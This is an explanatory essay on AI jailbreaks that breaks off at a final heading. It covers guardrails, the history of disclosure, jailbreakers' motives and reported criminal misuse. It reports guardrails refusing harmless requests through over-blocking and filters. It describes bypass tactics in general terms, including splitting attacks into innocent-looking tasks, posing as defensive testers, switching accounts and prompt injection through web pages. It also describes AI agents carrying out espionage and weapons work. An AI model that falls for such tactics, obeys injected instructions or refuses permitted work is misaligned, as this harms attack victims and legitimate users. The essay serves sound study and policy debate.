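# Why people test AI guardrails, and how developers should respond when someone reports a jailbreak

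## What a jailbreak is, and how security flaws came to be reported

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its guardrails, the measures a developer takes to stop the model from giving harmful help. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse to write ransomware or explain how to make a nerve agent, and people look for wordings that get an answer anyway. Someone who finds one can tell the developer, post it on social media or do neither. People disagree about which they should do, and much of the vocabulary of that debate comes from computer security, where researchers and software companies argued over a very similar question in the 1990s.

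### Guardrails and the ways past them

Developers stack several guardrails because each one fails some of the time. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Through account monitoring, the developer searches past conversations for patterns of misuse and shuts down attacks that got through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth". Anthropic released the model Fable 5 in June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small number of trusted partners could use. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company also began keeping customer data for 30 days for Fable 5 to study jailbreaks.

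Many of the requests that a classifier must allow or block are dual use, meaning they can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A request to find the weak points in a piece of code may come from the company that wrote the code or from someone who plans to attack it. Anthropic therefore sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits some uses, such as ransomware. It also blocks high-risk dual use, such as writing working attack code, although security professionals do this daily with their clients' permission. It allows much low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and intends to allow benign work such as debugging. To catch dangerous requests more reliably, the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this over-blocking the "safety margin".

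Because of this margin, a prompt may slip past a classifier and reach only material that the developer considered harmless. Getting past a guardrail therefore doesn't always mean getting dangerous help, and people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

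People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the second term, complained about this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). In a jailbreak, the person typing wants the model to misbehave. Prompt injection is an attack on an application built on top of a model, in which the application combines its developer's trusted instructions with outside text that contains its own instructions. Willison reports a demonstration in which a web page contained instructions for an AI system operating someone's computer to download and launch a file. The user had done nothing wrong and was the one at risk. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's definition, under which an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are combined.

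An ordinary break-in is different because the intruder gets into a company's computers or another customer's data, so the company has an obvious interest in hearing about the flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. When a policy mentioned flaws in the surrounding system, such as unauthorized access to data, the company accepted reports of them 91% of the time. Of the eleven companies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. Google said it refused them partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is true of Google's computers, but it leaves out the people a user might go on to harm with the model's answer.

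### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, which may be harmful or may lie within the safety margin. Anthropic calls the latter a minor jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in an area, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Despite the name, it need not work on every model or in every area.

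A jailbreak's breadth matters because causing serious harm usually takes several steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak gets help with one step and must do the rest alone, while a broad jailbreak is more likely to help with every step.

How many universal jailbreaks are found depends on the model and on who is looking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Both men find jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks better at first. Before its launch, testers inside and outside Anthropic spent thousands of hours red teaming it, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. By the end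 of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it, but expected that someone would eventually find one.

### How software flaws came to be reported

In the early years of computing, people who found a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone break into a system or do something it should forbid) told the vendor privately and waited. In November 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. A research centre at Carnegie Mellon University responded by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. Researchers sent their findings to the team, now called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which checked them, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was available.

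Vendors could put off a fix for as long as they liked. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), the security specialist Bruce Schneier recalled flaws that went unfixed for years and vendors that threatened or smeared researchers who spoke up. He later argued in *Debating Full Disclosure* that the cause was economic, since a flaw costs users far more than it costs the vendor, and so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem. Researchers tried announcing that a flaw existed while withholding the details, but vendors called the flaw "theoretical". According to Schneier, vendors began fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details.

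Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw immediately, without waiting for a fix. Its main venue was Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993 as an open forum for what USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, called "no-holds-barred discussion". Critics objected from the start that the list helped attackers. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that had appeared after researchers showed how the underlying flaws worked.

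Schneier granted that this happened. He proposed that both camps were trying to shrink what he called the window of exposure, which is the area under a curve of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw, rises as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes an exploit, a tool that lets people with no skill use the flaw. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, though never to zero, because many people don't install patches. Secrecy keeps the danger low for longer, if attackers have not found the flaw by themselves, and publication brings the patch sooner. Schneier judged that publication "helps much more than it hurts", but he was a partisan drawing on some eight years of watching the industry, and he offered no measurement. But he opposed distributing easy-to-use exploits, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control,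 if nobody could easily fix them and their misuse would do serious harm.

The compromise was to give the vendor time to fix the flaw before it became public. The researcher reports the flaw privately, both sides keep it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, and the researcher then publishes it. In 2001 CERT/CC allowed vendors 45 days, while Microsoft proposed 30. Software companies called this "responsible disclosure", and Schneier thought it worked only because the researcher could still threaten to publish. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC calls the word "responsible" too vague. The process is now more often called "coordinated disclosure", and the researcher and vendor negotiate the timing, sometimes through a third party.

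Companies later began to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, through programmes called bug bounties. Microsoft eventually agreed to run one too. About 40% of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied have one. Other companies run vulnerability disclosure programmes, which set out what people may test and how to report flaws but pay nothing.

Two international standards describe the procedure for vendors. ISO/IEC 29147 (2014, revised 2018) covers how to receive reports and tell users about a remedy, and ISO/IEC 30111 (2013, revised 2019) covers how to investigate and repair the flaw in between. ISO/IEC 29147 applies only to vendors that choose to practise disclosure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has since gone further by requiring suppliers to have a disclosure policy, as the American cybersecurity agency CISA notes in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work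 With Security Researchers* (2026).

CISA wrote that guidance with the US National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, and it fairly reflects what the software security field now considers good practice. The agencies want suppliers to open their programmes to everyone. They advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid the signer to reveal what they cover. They recommend a safe harbor, a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. They are wary of embargoes, since attackers may find the flaw independently in the meantime and each additional person or organisation told makes a leak more likely.

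### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

AI developers could in principle adopt all of this as it stands. Jailbreaks fit it imperfectly, for three reasons.

Developers often can't fix a jailbreak by patching a single fault. A software vulnerability usually comes from a programming mistake, which a programmer can find and correct, and the person who reported it can check the correction. A model learns to refuse through training, so no line of code contains the error. The developer can retrain the model or adjust a classifier, but a different wording may still get through. After one reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Piao and colleagues report that Google says fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave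 argue that this doesn't mean repairs must take long, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both views can be right, because a developer may block a reported technique within days and still be unable to promise that similar techniques won't work.

Distributing a fix is one part of the job that is easier for an AI developer. Most people use the leading models over the internet, so a new classifier protects every user of the service as soon as the developer switches it on, and nobody has to install anything. A developer that has released a model for download can't add a classifier to the copies people already have.

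Anyone who can write may find a jailbreak. Finding a flaw in an operating system generally takes training in how software works, but a jailbreak consists of ordinary language, so a curious teenager can try one. The text of a jailbreak prompt can also both explain a flaw and serve as a tool for exploiting it, which blurs a distinction that mattered to Schneier. But some jailbreaks need skilled prompting and many retries, and the record of Fable 5's testers suggests that strong classifiers can keep amateurs from finding universal jailbreaks, at least for a while.

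A jailbreak may also work on other companies' models. Software vendors can share a flaw too, and ISO/IEC 29147 describes coordination as especially important when several are affected. But shared software normally has a maintainer who can fix it. In *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), CERT/CC describes a weakness in all classifiers, such as image sorters, that are trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because the inventors of the method ran none of the affected products and nobody had a list of the companies that did. The leading developers are easy to identify when the flaw is a jailbreak, but a researcher who has signed an NDA with one of them may not be free to warn the others.

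### Four positions on disclosure

People who work on jailbreaks have drawn four conclusions from this history. Many jailbreakers publish at once, usually on X, and some do it to force a rapid fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to report privately and publish later, so that developers have time to fix the flaw but cannot suppress the finding. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and keep the findings confidential under an NDA to prevent working prompts from spreading. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) leave jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programmes. Google's reason is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

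## Why people test guardrails and post the results

Each of these positions assumes something about who finds jailbreaks and what they want. A developer will want secrecy if it pictures criminals, but will want to hear from jailbreakers if it pictures worried volunteers. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) asked jailbreakers themselves, interviewing 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the later evidence is less direct, coming from forum posts, chat logs and organised contests.

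### Whom the researchers interviewed

The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, on Twitter (now X), Discord and Slack. At the end of each interview they asked who else they should talk to. The 28 people they interviewed included machine learning engineers, professors, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Some worked at Microsoft or Google. Simon Willison was also interviewed. Almost all of the 28 were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk.

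The researchers held the interviews by video call, kept their questions loose, and explained the study's aims only afterwards. After the first interview, they also began asking people to share their screens and attack a model live, because a concrete example made the conversation better. The recordings totaled 1,603 minutes, or just under an hour per person.

The researchers analysed the interviews using grounded theory, which builds categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. Two of the researchers read three interviews together and tagged passages by topic. They then invited an interviewee to join them as a third coder and author because they valued his knowledge of the social side of the subject. An insider can catch jokes and references that an outsider would miss, but also has a stake in how the group comes across. The three coders divided ten more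 interviews between them and tagged another two together, and the first author tagged the remaining 13 alone. They applied 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, and the team sorted the tags into 16 categories.

The paper mostly avoids exact counts. "Most" means more than 14 people, "many" or "several" means seven to 13, and "some" means four to six. The aim was to map people's reasons, so a reason given by only one person is as interesting as a common one. The findings are therefore much more useful as a list of motives than as a ranking.

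### Curiosity, fun and worry

Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly for reasons that Inie and colleagues call intrinsic and divide into curiosity, fun and concern.

Some people were curious about what a model would do. One described thinking of a question, trying variation after variation in a kind of trance, and losing an hour or two without planning to. An attempt usually took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon. Some were curious for more serious reasons. One man said he had never in his career met a technology in such an ethical grey area, and another was trying to work out what the technology would mean for him. A few made art with the models and tested their limits as they might test a new kind of paint.

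Some people jailbroke models for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one person replied. Another had wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the comic-book character Drax. He settled for a story in which the two sat in the woods discussing their feelings, and found it funnier than the fight would have been. Several interviewees treated jailbreaking as a game in which the goal was to get a model to explain, for example, how to raise the dead, turn the world into paper clips or evade tax. According to the paper, hobbyists often counted it as a success when the model obeyed, so someone who asks about tax evasion may not care about the answer.

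Many interviewees were also worried. One wanted the public to stop believing that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had the technology under control, and thought that seeing a clever attacker defeat a guardrail would persuade people. Others feared misinformation or automated hacking. One had explained an attack to the owners of a website that generated illustrated children's stories. When the owners tried it, the site produced pictures of beheadings. Several doubted that offensive language, which had received most of the press attention, was the most serious harm.

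The external rewards were professional and social. Some interviewees tested models for a living or did security research. One hoped to be hired to do this work, and another thought he had to understand these models to keep working in his field. Others enjoyed getting credit for contributing to the discussion, or simply the attention. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. That request doesn't seem to have bypassed a guardrail, but the study covers people who made models do strange things as well as forbidden ones. The strange things probably account for some of the interviewees' cheerfulness.

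### How far the interviews reach

The interviews probably cover the visible scene of that winter well. One interviewee estimated that its core was at most a dozen people on Twitter, and the researchers also found that fairly few people published openly. By the end, new interviews added little to their categories.

The study is much weaker as evidence about jailbreakers in general, because it recruited people who posted their work and were willing to discuss it on camera with academics. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write scam messages has good reason to avoid both. The authors acknowledge that their interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime.

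The paper calls the activity "LLM red teaming", after the large language models on which chatbots run, and defines it by five characteristics: it seeks out limits, is manual, is a team effort, takes an "alchemist mindset" of mixing things to see what happens, and is "non-malicious". This definition also excludes people who jailbreak to do harm, so the paper can't show that most jailbreakers are harmless. It does show that harmless motives exist and were common among the people who did most to make jailbreaking popular.

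### Forums, chat logs and contests

Jailbreak sharing soon spread beyond a few group chats. In April 2023, Fortune described Jailbreak Chat, a website where Alex Albert collected prompts from Reddit and elsewhere. Visitors could add their own, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game, much as the interviewees had. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, though the count doesn't explain why people joined them.

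Chat logs suggest that many of the newcomers were copying. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) reports a search of 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for the typical wording of jailbreaks. The search found 6,403 matching messages but only 2,199 distinct texts, so each text appeared about three times on average. One well-known template accounted for 191 of the messages. Some of the repetition may come from one person pasting the same text repeatedly. The conversations also come from a site for comparing and testing models, and the paper warns against treating the rates as typical of ordinary use. Even so, the logs point to a kind of jailbreaker who hardly appears in the interviews. The interviewees liked inventing prompts, whereas someone who pastes in another person's prompt is more likely to want the refused content, although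 they may only want to see whether the prompt still works.

The large platforms have since become less welcoming to jailbreakers. In December 2025, Reddit banned its forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak under a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site (PiunikaWeb, 2025). X's new terms of service, effective 15 January 2026, explicitly forbid jailbreaking. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker who argues for open publication, drew attention to the change. If such groups move to private servers, researchers who recruit from public posts will see even less of them.

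In organised contests, the organiser sets the goal. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with the US standards institute NIST in late 2024. It was open to anyone living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Their task was to make three models break their rules as often as possible. In HackAPrompt, an online competition that Inie and colleagues discuss, players nearly always had to make a model print the same harmless phrase, over ten increasingly difficult levels. A winning entry is evidence of the player's skill, but not of whether they would want harmful material.

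Some organisers also screen for character. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 outsiders, mostly through a public announcement, to attack a new set of safety classifiers. Applicants answered open-ended questions, and one of Anthropic's models graded the answers for effort, skill and ethics. This is a sensible way to choose testers, but their good behaviour can't be used to estimate how everyone else behaves, for much the same reason as with the interviews.

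### Money and standing

Money was a minor theme in the interviews, perhaps because there was little to earn. Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. Since then, testing models has become a job, and some jailbreaks earn a bounty. The people who win bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic are largely missing from the forums because their NDAs forbid them to post, so a study of public posts alone would underestimate how many people do this for money.

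Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse the collections of prompts that companies and researchers use to test models. Some wanted to study jailbreaks people were using "in-the-wild", and others wanted to fill a technical or regulatory gap. The first group uses other people's posts as raw material. Professional testers were already doing this in the winter of the earlier study, when they told Inie and colleagues that they relied on Twitter to build up their own tools.

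Status is harder to measure as a motive than money. The interviewees mentioned social credit, but people seldom tell a stranger that they do something to look clever, so interviews probably understate it. The forums give better evidence because many are built around status. Visitors to Jailbreak Chat voted prompts up and down. Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, studied two collections that users could rank and compared the result to a literary canon.

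Keturakis interprets jailbreaks as a creative form of resistance to algorithms. He compares them to an artist going through a supermarket's self-checkout without buying anything and getting a receipt to prove it. He based this interpretation on texts he chose because they were typical, and he did not ask the people who wrote them. It fits the interviewees who were making art, but it fits less well with people who repeatedly paste in a template.

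### Refused requests, fiction and sex

Developers know that their models refuse some harmless requests, and Anthropic deliberately allows this to keep a safety margin. A novelist writing a convincing poisoner, or a programmer testing their own company's code, may reword a request just to get on with their work. These people probably would not call themselves red teamers or appear in a study of red teamers.

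The best evidence for this kind of irritation comes from Character.AI, a platform where people create their own chatbot characters and talk to other people's. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts from communities its users frequent. Some users complained that characters turned every conversation sexual, but far more complained about the platform's filters, which could stop a reply halfway through or interrupt a story at its climax. Users found this more annoying because the characters would still insult people for their gender or disabilities. Some then asked how to get around the filters, while others shared tricks they had tested, or showed off the outputs they had obtained and received compliments for them.

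Whether these requests were harmless depends partly on who made them. Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 in the United States at the time, and the researchers presume that it tightened its filters to protect minors. Many posts mention homework and missed classes, so some of the users who think the filter is pointless may be the minors it is meant for. In October 2025, the company announced that it would ban users under 18, which would weaken this reason for filtering what adults write.

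Sex probably isn't the motive for most jailbreaks. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, sexual roleplay was the main subject of fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships with a chatbot. Companionship and romance each accounted for about six times as many. Interest in sexual roleplay is probably higher than that figure suggests, since some of these communities prohibit explicit material and the researchers gave each post only one subject. But people who want fewer restrictions can also switch platforms instead of jailbreaking. *Technically Love* (2026) found that Reddit users who were unhappy with a platform's moderation often recommended another with looser rules. Switching is easier than repeatedly fighting a filter, at least for someone who isn't attached to a particular character.

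The chat logs that Zeng and colleagues studied also give some reason to doubt that irritation is the usual trigger. Jailbreak wording was concentrated in the first message of a conversation, while insults and threats built up as the conversation went on. If people mostly tried jailbreaks because a model had just refused them, the wording would probably appear later. But someone who was refused yesterday may well open today's conversation with a jailbreak, and there is no way to tell from the logs whether a person did so for that reason or for fun.

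Another motive, absent from the interviews, is public-spirited. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes people who suspect that a language model runs a social media account and reply with an instruction meant to make it reveal itself. The paper calls this jailbreaking, though under Willison's definition it is closer to prompt injection. These people want to expose a deception and have no other use for the model's output.

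### Why people post what they find

People can jailbreak a model without telling anyone, so those who post their results have some reason for posting, which may differ from their reason for trying the jailbreak.

Credit is the most obvious motive for posting results. People who want it have reason to post quickly, because developers watch the same forums and a prompt that works this week may fail next week. The interviewees cared about who had found what. One of them, who had written a widely read collection of jailbreaks, was anxious to make clear that most of the examples were other people's.

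People who post also get help. One interviewee compared the group chats to improvised theatre, where somebody offers an odd idea and the others build on it. This makes it worth sharing a prompt that only half works, or simply asking for advice, as Character.AI users did. Some people post just for the exchange. One interviewee, who had performed improvised comedy, said that publishing a result and answering the people who responded was itself a form of play.

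People also publish jailbreak prompts to prove that they work. Anyone can claim to have broken a model, and developers sometimes dispute such claims, as Anthropic did after the launch of Fable 5. A screenshot is only slightly better evidence than a bare claim, because it can be edited or cropped to hide the earlier part of the conversation. Even a genuine screenshot can mislead, because models give different answers to the same prompt. One interviewee described people who regenerated an answer many times and got a toxic one in 12 tries out of 100. A screenshot of one of those 12 would not show the other 88. Publishing the whole prompt lets others check the claim by running it themselves, but it also gives a working prompt to anyone who wants one.

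Some people post to warn users or other builders. One interviewee wanted software developers to know about prompt injection because he thought there were some applications they shouldn't build until someone found a fix. Such a warning often doesn't need to include the working prompt. Its readers need to know that the danger exists and which products it affects.

A jailbreaker may post a method to pressure the AI developer, expecting it to fix only what has been published, as software vendors once did. The interviews offer some support for this, since participants saw their methods stop working from week to week during the study. Inie and colleagues attribute this partly to the openness of the community, which made the holes easier to close. They didn't compare posted jailbreaks with privately reported ones, so we can't tell from the study whether posting was necessary.

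People who rely on a jailbreak, whether for a novel, erotic fiction or fraud, have a reason not to post it, because they lose it when the developer notices. They do better to copy jailbreaks from the forums and contribute none. Public posts therefore will overrepresent people who enjoy finding jailbreaks, want an audience or hope for a fix, and underrepresent people who want to keep using the answers.

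### One screenshot, three people

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to open a common door lock without the key. Someone finds a wording that gets the explanation, and three people post a screenshot of the prompt and answer on the same day.

Suppose three people each post a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock, along with the chatbot's answer. A student posts them on Reddit because she enjoyed the puzzle of getting past the refusal and wants her friends there to admire her for it. She owns no lockpicks and hasn't read the answer to the end. A locksmith posts them in a Discord group for his trade because he is fed up that the chatbot refused him twice that week while he was writing a handout for apprentices. He intends to use the answer in the handout. A retired teacher who is afraid of burglars posts them on X and names the company because she wants it to block the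 prompt. She uses the answer only as evidence that the prompt works.

Their motives and intended uses differ, but a burglar who comes across any of the three posts reads the same instructions. Whether they help him depends on whether the answer is correct, whether he could already have found it in a video, and how good the lock is. The student's innocence doesn't affect this. If the teacher's post spreads furthest, it may do the most to get the prompt blocked and also expose it to the most burglars. Covering the prompt with a black bar before posting would change the likely effect without changing her motive.

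Motive is no better a guide to how someone will use the answer. The locksmith acted out of irritation at being refused, and a burglar who had asked the same question could just as easily have done the same. The intended use also doesn't determine the effect. An apprentice might leave the handout on a bus, and a burglar might find that the instructions are wrong.

Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction. One said that nobody should care if he gets a chatbot to be rude to him in private, but that it becomes a problem when the same trick makes a bot abuse other people on social media. From such remarks, Inie and colleagues derived two questions to ask about any harm: whether the person intended to get the harmful output, and whether it harms him or somebody else. Someone who asks for something dangerous and hurts only himself got what he asked for, as did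 a phone scammer, but the scammer harms other people.

Researchers who study large collections of chats usually can't ask the users about their motives. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, assembled 2.2 million conversations and defined a jailbreak by its outcome because intent is hard to measure reliably. Even in a sample of conversations from jailbreaking events at the hacker conference DEF CON, they found mostly general-knowledge questions and tests of the system. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's text and the model's as toxic, and found 36,288 of them. These were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, which supports the view that amateurs can jailbreak models. But toxic wording is a poor measure of harm. The locksmith's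 polite exchange would probably count as a normal conversation, while a vulgar story that a user wrote with a chatbot and showed to nobody would count as a successful jailbreak.

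## Who bypasses guardrails to do harm, and whether a developer can tell

Most of what outsiders know about people who jailbreak models to commit crimes comes from AI developers, who can read the conversations on their own services and publish accounts of the misuse they find. Security companies have added a few cases, and one researcher has interviewed former members of an armed group.

### Spies, thieves and weapons engineers

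In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Its operators chose the targets and built a system that ran Claude Code with little supervision. Claude searched the targets' networks, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators got past Claude's refusal training by breaking the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and claiming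 to be doing legitimate defensive testing.

This account depends on Anthropic's word, and the company described the victims only by type. Some parts are easier to believe because they embarrass Anthropic, such as the guardrails failing and Claude sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as a stolen secret. But Anthropic, which sells AI, also concluded that security teams should use more AI for defence. Its post first claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

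Other reports from 2025 describe more ordinary criminals. In August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. In October, OpenAI (2025) reported banning accounts whose users were trying to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers.

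Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the longest list of cases, covering activity the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking spy group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

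Other users were working on weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's guardrails blocked many but not all of its requests. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, since it came back to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to program a swarm of drones that could choose and attack targets, including people, without a human decision. The team got as far as testing the code on real hardware.

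Anthropic is again the main source. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method that the Russian spy group used against hotel guests, which supports that part of the account, but the evidence for Claude's role comes from Anthropic's own records. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* discusses the cyber cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It doesn't compare them with campaigns by similar groups working without AI, so the size of the uplift (what people can do with the model that they couldn't do with the tools they already had) is a matter of judgement.

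None of the misuse involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models, except for one attempt to copy a model by training another on its answers. Fable 5's stronger classifiers may be part of the reason. But criminals also had little time to try, because the model came out only in June 2026 and the US government had it taken off the market for part of the summer.

Some criminals don't need to jailbreak anything themselves. Google describes underground services, such as Xanthorox, that claim to run their own AI model but actually pass requests to jailbroken commercial ones. The company whose model answers a request may see only the reseller's account.

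### Boko Haram and the Russian cybercriminals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support their call for better disclosure by citing reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in Nigeria, trains its members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

The report about Boko Haram comes from a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. They told her that both main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to work on explosives, identify captured weapons, and plan and review attacks. Foreign jihadists, including some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended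 one session. The trainers brought laptops and taught jailbreaking as well as ordinary prompting.

Each faction then set up specialist units of five to 20 members, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the models themselves and had to pass their questions up. When a model refused, the units asked their trainers for help, changed accounts or tried another company's model. Former members described refusals as a manageable nuisance.

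The group's gains from AI are less clear. Former members credited it with more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure the improvement, and HSToday reports that she does not claim AI enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. ASIS International quotes a bolder passage from the study, which says that several improvements together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks". The interviews can't show how much of this was due to AI, because a fighter who saw a bigger explosion doesn't know what the bomb maker would have managed with a manual and more practice. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* quotes Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, who calls AI a "force multiplier" for what such groups already do and thinks it less likely to produce new kinds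 of attack.

There is fairly good evidence that Boko Haram used AI. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade, and members of two rival factions gave her similar accounts. But they spoke from memory, and the developers have not publicly matched their accounts to conversations on their services. OpenAI told the New York Times that such use violated its policies, while Google and Anthropic pointed to protections in their models (Aleke, 2026, *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations*).

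The evidence is also older than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest when they write that malicious actors are already abusing frontier models. Most of the use that Juelich describes dates from 2024, and the companies say their guardrails have improved a great deal since. ASIS International finds that claim debatable and cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. That figure is hard to interpret because terrorists also ask questions that a model should answer.

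Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name the Russian cybercriminals, but two cases from 2026 fit the description. *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, by the security company Trend Micro, documents one in detail. A Russian speaker posed as a patriotic American veteran on a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, whom he hoped to defraud with cryptocurrency schemes. He jailbroke Google's Gemini and had it write his posts, manage his servers and guess passwords. He left his working files exposed online, so Trend Micro could read what he had typed. He once complained to Gemini that his bot had posted every 20 minutes all night and that Russian slang had slipped into the posts.

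His results were modest. He cracked 29 website administrator accounts, got into at least one company and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet. His own token brought in no meaningful returns, and the chatbot he had built for his followers didn't work. He started the channel in 2021, more than four years before he began using AI for it, so his use of Gemini doesn't explain the whole audience. Trend Micro sells protection against this sort of crime, but it worked from the man's own files, which makes this the best-supported case of a criminal jailbreak described here.

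The other candidate is a man who calls himself Trim. University of Hong Kong's *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude to Turn into an AI-Powered Penetration Testing Platform* (2026) relays a report on him by the security company Cato. In March 2026 he appeared on a Russian-language crime forum and shared what he claimed were ways around Claude Opus's guardrails. He reportedly built an automated tool from jailbroken models to search systems for weaknesses. People on crime forums have reasons to exaggerate, and his claims don't show that he broke into anything.

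### Nobody has counted the malicious share

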